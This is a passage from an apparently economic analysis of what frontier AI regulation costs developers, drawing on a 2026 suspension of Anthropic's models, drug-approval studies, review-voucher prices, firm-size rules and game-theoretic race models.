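| Just above the revenue threshold in California and New York | $500 million in revenue | 7% | 20% |
| Smallest "large developer" under the FRONTIER Act | $333 million in AI development spending | 11% | 30% |
| Smallest "very large developer" under the FRONTIER Act | $3.3 billion in AI development spending | 1% | 3% |
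| Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace | $70 billion in operating costs | 0.05% | 0.14% |

Either bill is too small to influence Anthropic's decision about its next model, but the same bill could determine whether a company that has just crossed a threshold stays in the business. The table probably exaggerates this difference, because a small developer releases fewer models and needs fewer people to document them. It also counts work that a careful company would do anyway. But it leaves out the cost of a data centre that could resist a foreign intelligence service and of the research time that strict security takes up, either of which could be far more expensive than the reports.

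Monitoring may also cost more than the reports do. If it added 5 percent to the cost of serving customers, as assumed earlier, Anthropic would have spent about $120 million on monitoring in the first half of 2026, or 0.7 percent of its revenue for the period.

The true cost could be higher when computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware, so using computation for monitoring may leave less for customers. If serving capacity is fixed, a 5 percent overhead reduces the number of answers the company can sell by 4.8 percent. At unchanged prices, this would have meant about $780 million less revenue in the half-year, more than six times the cost of the computation itself. Anthropic could have avoided part of the loss by raising prices, moving capacity from research, or renting more at short notice. Evaluations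 that need a lot of computation also cost a developer more when it is turning customers away than when it has idle chips.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a suspension in the United States began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, which made the abilities of its restricted Mythos models available to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* lists the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice that of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched in late May.

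The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), this included those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone to be sure that it complied. It had little choice if it could not check the nationality of each person using an account.

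Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to reports cited by Engadget. Anthropic defended its safeguards. Amazon knows the technology well, so its warning deserved attention, but its interests were mixed. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, resells its models and competes with it, according to Hindustan Times. Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the government also feared misuse by the military intelligence services of China, Russia and other hostile countries.

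The order also came during a political dispute. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the order to argue against it, while Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated removing the company from his department. The dispute makes it hard to know how far the government acted on the technical danger alone, and whether it would have treated another developer the same way.

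In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted organisations that defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Engadget puts the number of these organisations at around 100. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day, 19 days after the order.

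As conditions for selling the models again, Anthropic promised to find and address security risks in them, work with the government on protocols, and report malicious activity, according to Infostart. It also introduced a safeguard that blocks the technique the government had found for bypassing Fable 5's protections. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, so Anthropic had no assurance that it could keep selling the models.

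### What the shutdown did to revenue

All 19 days of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent, its fastest rate of the year, and the company made its first operating profit. Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, when both models were back on sale. This difference is not good evidence that suspensions help a developer's business.

Better explanations are that customers could still buy Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models during the shutdown, and that demand for all of them was rising quickly. Subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, according to The Next Web, so Anthropic lost no separate fee from them for 11 of the 19 days. It did lose the per-token fees that software companies would have paid.

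A rough estimate of the loss requires assuming how much the two models would have raised sales. Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter and $184 million in the third, so 19 days of company-wide sales were worth about $2.4 billion to $3.5 billion. If the models would have raised sales by 10 percent, the shutdown cost $240 million to $350 million in revenue. Without the shutdown, second-quarter growth would have been about 150 percent instead of 144. Nobody could detect a difference that small in accounts where growth ranged from 47 to 144 percent within two quarters.

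The loss in profit could be smaller, because a company short of computing capacity can use the chips reserved for one model to serve another. It could also be larger and come later, if customers concluded that Anthropic's best models might suddenly become unavailable and signed contracts with a rival. Growth did slow in the third quarter, as it would have in that case, but several other causes would have had the same effect. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions a strong competing model from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Opus versions, problems with Fable's data retention rules, and a possible seasonal dip.

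Anthropic returned to an operating loss because it rented computing capacity at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It rents such capacity when demand exceeds what it has booked in advance, and usually pays more per unit for it. The loss therefore does not suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers. By 31 October, sales were running at about $81 billion a year, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

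Quarterly totals for one company that has grown about thirteenfold in a year cannot separate these causes. A sound study would need daily sales by customer. It could compare customers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with similar customers who did not, and check whether the first group moved more of their spending to rivals during or after the shutdown. Anthropic has this data, and outsiders could try a cruder version of the study using traffic from a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

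The 19-day shutdown took up roughly a fifth of the time that Fable 5 was the newest model of its line, because Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.1, by September. Under the delay formula, with the 26-week rate of erosion used earlier, the estimated loss is about 8 percent of the model's gross value.

### Delays by region and delays by choice

A delay in one region costs less than a worldwide delay of the same length. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, but in the EU only 114 days later, on 13 July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy questions. If a region accounts for a fifth of a model's extra profit, a delay of that length there costs about 8 percent of gross value at the 26-week rate, the same as a 19-day worldwide delay.

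A similar dispute in Italy affected a product already on sale. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Both cases show that European rules can delay access to AI products, but they concern privacy law and predate the AI Act. They are weak evidence about the cost of the Act's safety duties, which require different work.

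Developers also delay models without being ordered to. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company evidently thought the delay was worth the cost, even while it was racing to meet demand and preparing to sell shares. But we can't infer from this what the same delay would cost if the law required it. A company that chooses to delay can do so when it would lose little money, use the chips for other work in the meantime, and resume as soon as its engineers are satisfied. A regulator might impose the delay at the worst moment and not lift it until an official has time to look at the evidence.

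Anthropic is also freer than most companies to accept a delay. Its prospectus describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily force the company to release a model sooner. A developer under more pressure from its investors might not have made the same choice, so Anthropic's behaviour may be a poor guide to the rest of the industry's.

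Long contracts for computing capacity could make future delays more expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice what Anthropic would earn in a year at its second-quarter pace. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses.

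If a regulator holds back one model, the developer can use these chips to serve customers with another or to do research. An order that stopped all its frontier models would leave it paying about $280 million a day for capacity it could not use to earn money. Slower growth is also more dangerous for Anthropic than for a company that rents by the month, because Anthropic has booked the capacity before knowing whether it will have the revenue to pay for it. However, it can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

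### What Anthropic told its investors about regulation

Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, which relays Reuters. But the company warns in its prospectus that official hostility could also drive away commercial customers, partners and investors. It cites the June restrictions as an example and says that similar measures could recur and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome.

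According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that future US rules on dealings with China could impose new compliance duties, require controls on who uses its models, and limit where it may deploy them. The prospectus also warns that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster.

Such warnings are weak evidence of a risk's size, because shareholders can sue a company if a danger it omitted materialises, and listing too many dangers does it little harm. Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages, according to Ekonomist, and includes catastrophes for humanity as well as changes in policy. NDTV Profit notes that SpaceX's prospectus contained a similar warning about its relations with the government, though Anthropic's goes further.

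The conditions Anthropic sets on its commitments are more informative. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. This fits the earlier finding that a delay costs a developer far less when its rivals share it. Embedded evaluators mainly take up staff time and reduce secrecy somewhat. Anthropic benefits from describing itself as responsible, so its stated position is not neutral evidence, but it has backed its commitment to embedded evaluators with money and access.

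According to thezvi, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and it tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will expect a month's delay to slow every later model too, a loss the delay formula omits. Whether it is right depends on how much such work speeds up research, and neither the accounts nor the June shutdown shows how much.

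### What a share price can reveal

Anthropic sold shares in its November IPO at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026), carrying an AP report, values the company at $1.5 trillion at that price. Some investors worried about a crackdown by the incoming Democratic Congress, but buyers evidently did not expect new rules to make frontier AI unprofitable. The price does not show how much more they would have paid without the prospect of those rules.

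An event study is a way to estimate that difference. Researchers choose a day on which investors learned something about a law and use the wider market's movement to predict how a company's shares would have moved without the news. They attribute the gap between the actual and predicted returns, called the abnormal return, to the news. The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time.

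This test could not be applied to Anthropic for the June restriction because the company's shares began trading only on 19 November. Part-owners such as Amazon had traded shares, but Amazon has many other businesses and had warned the government about the models. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, investors may have already expected it. If they thought a veto 70 percent likely, the price change on the day would reflect only 30 percent of the bill's effect on the value of the shares. Other news can also distort the measurement. In the days around Anthropic's listing, investors were reacting to the removal of Nvidia's chief executive.

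Even a perfect event would reveal only large effects. At a 10 percent discount rate, a new law costing Anthropic $100 million a year forever would lower the company's value by $1 billion, or about 0.07 percent of $1.5 trillion. If its shares typically move by 3 percent a day for unrelated reasons, a single day's effect has to be about 6 percent to be distinguishable from those movements. To detect an effect of 0.07 percent, a researcher would have to average over about 8,000 such events. If a law came as a surprise and investors expected it to destroy a tenth of the company's value, the effect would be visible at once.

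## What approval rules did to investment in other industries

Economists have much better data on medicines than on AI models. The United States made drug approval far stricter in 1962, and researchers have had decades to count the products that followed. The comparison with drugs is also part of the political debate over AI. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes the idea, reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. The president's chief of staff later distanced the administration from the remark.

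### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA refused it within a fixed period. The 1962 law removed that deadline and gave the FDA control over tests on patients, as well as requiring proof that a drug works. The United States therefore moved from a review with a deadline, like the one in the American AI Security Act, to a full licence.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new drugs containing a compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 US drug law, he used data up to 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs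 a year for the later period, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

This is a strong conclusion to base on 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that drop to changes in demand, and his model predicts a recovery that never came. If companies were running out of easy discoveries, his method would also count the resulting decline as an effect of the law.

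Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas make this criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* and list other possible causes. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious. Advances in science had also made safety tests more thorough and expensive, and companies might have adopted them without a law. To separate the law's effect from these other causes, Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. Companies there faced the same scientific problems and the same scandal, but did not have to formally prove that a drug worked until 1971.

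Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen threefold without the law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. More detailed estimates are that the law raised the cost of each new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. These estimates may be too low, because Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies developed many of their drugs with the American market in mind. The comparison also relies on only two years of British data from before the change.

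The law affected several terms of the earlier formula for a model's value. Tests became more expensive. The FDA's average decision time rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human tests reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Because these changes happened together, the study cannot show how much of the damage came from delay, the part that matters most for AI developers.

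Neither study shows that companies invested less, and a rule can make each project less productive without reducing an industry's total spending. American spending on drug research rose severalfold over the same period, even though each dollar produced fewer drugs. One reason may be that new drugs sold better. The number introduced fell by two thirds, from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71, but average yearly sales per drug in the first three years rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million. The combined early sales of new drugs therefore fell by only about 40 percent.

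Peltzman also estimated that the law made consumers lose more from missing useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. This estimate leaves out the law's effect on safety, so it cannot show whether the law was worthwhile.

### Longer trials and the choice of projects

Longer testing can also change which products companies try to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines this for cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longest for the patients who would survive longest anyway. For example, a company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for prostate cancer that had not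 spread.

Budish and colleagues divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and stage and counted the trials open to patients in each group between 1973 and 2011. A group with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials on average. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with nearly 12,000 for cancers that had spread to distant organs.

This pattern might only mean that early cancers are harder to treat with drugs, or that there is less demand for drugs to treat them. Blood cancers provide a way to check, because the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints such as blood cell counts as evidence that a leukaemia drug works, so a company does not have to wait to see how long patients live. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers, and the number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose. Among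 the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers did not clearly have more trials. This suggests that the shorter wait explains the difference, though blood cancers could differ from others in some other way that matters only for patients who live longer.

Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year before a drug can be sold reduces research investment by 7 to 23 percent, or 0.6 to 1.9 percent for each month of delay if the effect is spread evenly. They measured investment by the number of trials, so the estimate does not directly show how much money companies withdrew.

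Some of the shift away from slow projects is sensible, because society also benefits from getting a drug sooner. For each 10-point rise in survival, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and privately funded trials by about 13 percent. Budish and colleagues suggest that private trials fell more because companies may care too much about early profits, and because companies usually file for a patent at discovery, so a long trial uses up much of the patent's 20 years. The data are not enough to determine which reason matters more.

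Requiring long tests only for models with new dangerous abilities could similarly steer AI developers towards small upgrades. A quick test that reliably predicted real harm would reduce this effect, as blood counts did for leukaemia. But a surrogate endpoint can mislead, since a drug may lower the level of a protein associated with prostate cancer without helping the patient live longer. AI benchmark results can likewise improve without any reduction in real harm.

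### What drug companies pay for four months

Drug companies buy and sell the right to a faster review, so its price gives some idea of how much they value speed. The FDA awards a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for certain drugs, including some for rare childhood diseases, and the company can use the voucher for another drug or sell it. A voucher shortens the FDA's review from ten months to six, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*.

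That article gives the 2024 prices in the table below. The January to April 2026 prices are from Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*, and the June price is from BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* (2026). Ultragenyx (2026) announced the first October sale itself and made a second announcement a week later.

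| Announced | Seller | Price | Price per month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Valneva | $103 million | $26 million |
| August 2024 | Ipsen | $158 million | $40 million |
| January 2026 | Jazz | $200 million | $50 million |
| February 2026 | Cyprium | $205 million | $51 million |
| April 2026 | Rocket | $180 million | $45 million |
| June 2026 | Denali | $195 million | $49 million |
| 7 October 2026 | Ultragenyx | $210 million | $53 million |
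| 14 October 2026 | Ultragenyx | $203 million | $51 million |

A one-month head start was therefore worth about $50 million to buyers in 2026. It would be worth less for an average drug, because only companies with unusually profitable drugs have reason to buy. Ignoring discounting, a four-month head start is worth $200 million for a drug that earns $600 million a year in profit.

Scarcity may explain part of the price. The childhood disease programme lapsed in December 2024, and prices rose while Congress argued over its renewal. Congress renewed it in February 2026, and it will now run until at least 2029, but BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) reports that the going rate was still above $150 million in April. The price data are also incomplete, because 13 vouchers were sold for undisclosed amounts, according to the online tracker PRV Watch (2025).

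Rivalry between companies can also raise a voucher's price. Knight sold a voucher for $125 million in the market's early days, and its chief executive said that a large company might want one to catch up with a competitor or to keep a competitor from getting it, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Part of the price may therefore reflect sales the buyer expects to take from a rival, which would benefit the buyer but do little for patients.

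Delay appears to cost a leading AI developer much more than $50 million a month. In the earlier example with an extra profit of $10 billion a year at launch, a 30-day delay that rivals escape costs about $770 million, or 15 times as much. The rough estimate for Anthropic's 19-day suspension works out to $380 million to $550 million a month, though this is revenue rather than profit. A company just above California's revenue threshold, however, brings in only about $42 million a month.

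A government with a queue of AI models awaiting approval could learn how much delay costs developers by auctioning places at the front. But this would let the richest developers buy a longer lead over the others.

### First products, size limits and privacy rules

Regulators may take longest to approve the first product of a new type. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, finds that the first medical device of a new type spent about 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in FDA approval than later ones. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval became noticeably faster once the FDA had published guidelines for that type of device. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device.

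A similar seven-month wait would be very expensive for an AI developer. Open-weight models trail frontier models by an estimated four months, so a free equivalent might be available before the developer could start selling. A deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act would limit the wait. Under a licence without a deadline, publishing the test criteria early would shorten it at little expense.

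Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimate that these rules cost the firms they cover as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. Some firms may report fewer employees than they have, so the drop may overstate how many stay small. A developer near a compute threshold could likewise be tempted to understate its estimate of training compute.

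Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, find that French firms just below the 50-employee limit are less likely to innovate. They also respond less when demand for their products grows, presumably because expanding would take them over the limit. The researchers estimate that the rules reduce innovation in the French economy by 5 to 6 percent. The lost innovations are mostly small improvements, because a firm with a major invention has enough to gain from growing past the limit.

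The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers companies of every size. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compare young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, the European companies received fewer investments and less money relative to the American ones. If some investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, this comparison overstates the worldwide loss of investment, because each dollar moved lowers the European total and raises the American one.

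Later evidence also points to a substantial effect on small businesses. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) finds that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Frontier AI laws don't cover most start-ups, so they should affect small businesses much less.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

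Out of Control contrasts AI models, which often last only 10 to 15 months, with drugs, which take 10 to 15 years to develop. Most of those years go into research and trials, not the FDA's decision. Carpenter and Ezell likewise note that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments beforehand. AI evaluations take only weeks or months, but they delay a product with a much shorter life. An eight-year drug trial uses up 40 percent of a 20-year patent, while a 60-day wait that rivals don't face costs 22 percent of a model's gross value at the 26-week rate used earlier.

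Patents make waiting for approval less risky for a drug company, because rivals cannot sell the same compound in the meantime. Since 1984, US law has also extended some drug patents by half a year for each year of trials, with a maximum extension of five years. Congress cannot restore an AI developer's lead once a rival has overtaken it.

Approval rules can also protect an inventor from cheap copies. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Easier entry discouraged innovation, but consumers gained more from the competition than they lost from the reduced innovation. A frontier model's developer would get little of this protection, because distilled copies can fall below the compute threshold.

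Peltzman's finding about consumers does not carry over to AI, because he compared drug buyers' gains and losses. A bad drug usually does most of its harm to the person who takes it, whereas an AI-assisted attack would mostly harm people other than the model's users. Who is harmed does not change the profit a developer loses by waiting for approval.

A large drug trial also usually settles whether the drug works well enough to sell. An AI evaluation leaves much more doubt, so a regulator without a deadline could keep asking for more tests, and a model that has passed could still be suspended. Waiting for approval would therefore give investors in AI less certainty than it gives investors in drugs.

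Drug approval may also have helped companies by showing buyers which products worked, a possibility Peltzman considered. If many drugs had been ineffective before 1962, an independent judgment of quality could have increased demand for new ones enough to outweigh the cost of the law. Private companies had little reason to provide that judgment, because people could use it without paying, and buyers would distrust an evaluator paid by the manufacturer. But the number of new drugs fell. For AI, tests of reliability might attract business customers such as banks and hospitals, but these customers have little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risk.

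The table gives the likely effect on frontier AI compared with the original finding.

| Finding elsewhere | Likely effect for frontier AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter approval doubled the research cost of a new drug | Smaller with a deadline, unknown under an open-ended licence | Tests are shorter but settle less |
| Each extra year of waiting cut cancer research by 7 to 23 percent | Larger per month if rivals escape the wait | A lead lasts months and has no patent behind it |
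| Four months of speed sold for about $200 million | Larger for the leading developers, smaller for minor ones | The leaders earn far more per month than most drugs |
| The first device of a type waited longest | Unknown | It depends on deadlines and published criteria |
| Firms stayed below 50 employees and innovated less | Smaller for the leaders, unknown for challengers | The leaders are far above the thresholds |
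| Privacy law reduced funding for young companies | Smaller | Most start-ups are exempt |
| Certification could raise demand | Smaller for tests of catastrophic risk | Most of the people protected are not customers |

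## Rival developers, relocation and the pace of investment

A delay costs a developer far less when its rivals must wait too, so a rule's effect on industry investment depends on which developers it covers. Suppose two developers would each spend $4 billion on their next model, and assume again that a model's gross value grows with the square root of its budget. If both must wait 30 days, each cuts its budget by about 2.4 percent at the 26-week rate of erosion, and their total spending falls from $8 billion to $7.8 billion. If only one must wait, it cuts its budget by about 22 percent, to $3.1 billion.

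The exempt developer's response depends on whether it gains the profit its rival loses. If customers keep their old model for another month, the exempt developer still spends $4 billion, and total investment falls to $7.1 billion. If it wins all the profit its rival lost, it raises its budget to about $5 billion, and total investment rises to $8.1 billion. A rule that binds only some developers may therefore have little effect on total investment while shifting much of it to exempt companies.

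### Speed or care

Developers also choose how carefully to work. Suppose customers will pay the two developers a total of $10 billion. The developers split this equally if they work at the same pace, but one that rushes while the other takes care gets $8 billion. Each developer that rushes also makes accidents more likely, which costs it and its rival an expected $2 billion each. The table gives the resulting profits in billions of dollars.

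| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 0, B earns 6 |
| A rushes | A earns 6, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Developer A earns $1 billion more by rushing, whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn $1 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

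If a duty of care binds both developers, each ends up with $5 billion. If it binds only A, A ends up with nothing and B with $6 billion, which is the outcome opponents of national rules fear. Even then, only one developer rushes, so accidents are less likely than with no rule. The dilemma also depends on how much of the damage a company bears itself. Rushing brings in an extra $3 billion of revenue in this example, so a company that expected to lose more than that by rushing would take care without a law.

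Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replace the two choices with a sliding scale. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how capable any team is, every team chooses

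s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If teams mind a rival's success only half as much, the danger disappears for two teams and falls to 60 percent for five. A higher μ also reduces it, because skill then matters more than taking risks.

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the winner chooses a safety level proportional to its lead over the second team, so it takes little care when that lead is narrow. With two teams, this raises the average chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. This is a possible drawback of laws that require developers to publish how capable their models are, though rivals can already test any model on sale. Confidential reports to a regulator would not have this effect.

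The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. With two teams and the same values, a rule requiring a safety level of 0.9 from both would reduce the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, and each team would still win half the time. If the rule applied to only one team, the unregulated team would do best by choosing a safety level of about 0.75, up from 0.5 without a rule. It would gain less from taking further risks because it can already expect to beat a careful opponent. The chance of disaster would be about 20 percent, and the regulated team's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 36 percent.

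In this model, even a one-sided rule makes the race safer, though it reduces the regulated team's chance of winning. This result holds only if the exempt team believes its rival will obey the rule, and if a team that causes a disaster loses everything it hoped to win. A company that expected to keep most of its profits after a disaster would take more risks. The teams in the model choose how carefully to work but not how much to invest, so it cannot explain their spending.

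### A weak rule on the wrong company

A rule can also bind only some of the companies working on the same product. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a general-purpose developer builds an AI model and a specialist, such as a maker of medical software, adapts it. In the simplest version, each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Customers pay for safety, so revenue equals the final level of safety. The table assumes the companies split revenue equally.

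| Minimum safety level | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The companies reach 0.50 without a minimum, and a minimum of 0.49 reduces safety. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without help, so it stops working on safety and keeps the savings. With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and safety can fall by as much as a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by doing its share. The paper proves that for any split that gives each company some revenue, some weak minimum reduces safety.

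Requirements on both companies can double safety and raise each company's profit by a third. Voluntary promises to do more would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it had agreed. The law makes the promise credible, which is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Both results assume perfect compliance and that the specialist cannot remove safety the developer has built in, although it can when the weights are open. The frontier laws avoid this problem by putting most of their duties on the original developer. The problem is more relevant to rules about how models are used, such as the EU's postponed duties for hiring software. Customers also pay little for protection against catastrophes, so a developer has little such work to cut when someone else becomes responsible for it.

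### Moving, publishing or keeping the model

A developer that trains its models abroad is still subject to a law that covers every model sold in a market, as the EU's does, unless it stops selling there. A rule on training itself is easier to avoid, because the developer can rent computing power in another country. Chinese companies already rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes as a harder loophole to close than unauthorised distillation. The FRONTIER Act defines its tiers by what a company trains, earns and spends, so an American developer would probably have to move much more than its chips abroad to avoid the Act.

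A developer that expected a suspension might be tempted to publish the model's weights first, which would defeat the suspension but make it hard to charge for the model, since anyone could run it. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, and the six largest together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing may not explain the whole gap, because the companies differ in other ways too, but few developers with large sales would accept a loss of revenue near that size to avoid a 30-day review. Leakage is more likely to come from customers who switch to a foreign open-weight model while they wait for the American one.

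Keeping the best model inside the company is cheaper than relocating. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already often do this for months. A review that blocks only sales doesn't affect internal use, so the company has no reason to slow its research spending.

A company could also spend more on work that no threshold counts. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computation fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5 to 55 percent. The EU and the FRONTIER Act count both toward a finished model's total, but the remaining 38 percent goes to other work. Experiments that never become part of a model add nothing to its total, even if the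 company learns from them how to build a better one.

### What repeated reviews do to a lead

Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, or 120 days. If open-weight developers keep to their schedule, a 30-day review would leave the closed developer about 90 days to sell its model without an equally good free alternative, and a 60-day review would leave about 60.

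Reviews of later models reduce the lead further only if each review also delays work on the next model. The table shows how long each model would be on sale before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

| Review | If work on the next model continues | If each review delays the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 90 days for every model | 60 days for the second model, none for the fourth |
| 60 days | 60 days for every model | None for the second model; the fourth arrives 120 days after its open equivalent |

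If a company released a new model every four months, a 30-day review that held up development would use up its whole lead in a little over a year. The review could hold up development if the rule also barred internal use during that time, or if the company needed revenue from one model to pay for the next. The leading developers can raise money elsewhere and would keep their researchers at work, so the middle column fits them better. The right-hand column may be a better fit for smaller developers.

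The table treats open-weight developers as independent of the companies they follow, but many of them learn from the models those companies release. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and that they recover half of that gap through distillation. If followers have to wait for a release before they can copy it, a review delays them too, so a 30-day review could shorten the lead by anywhere from zero to 30 days. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If these defences last, they lengthen the lead, but delaying a release would then slow followers less.

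### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

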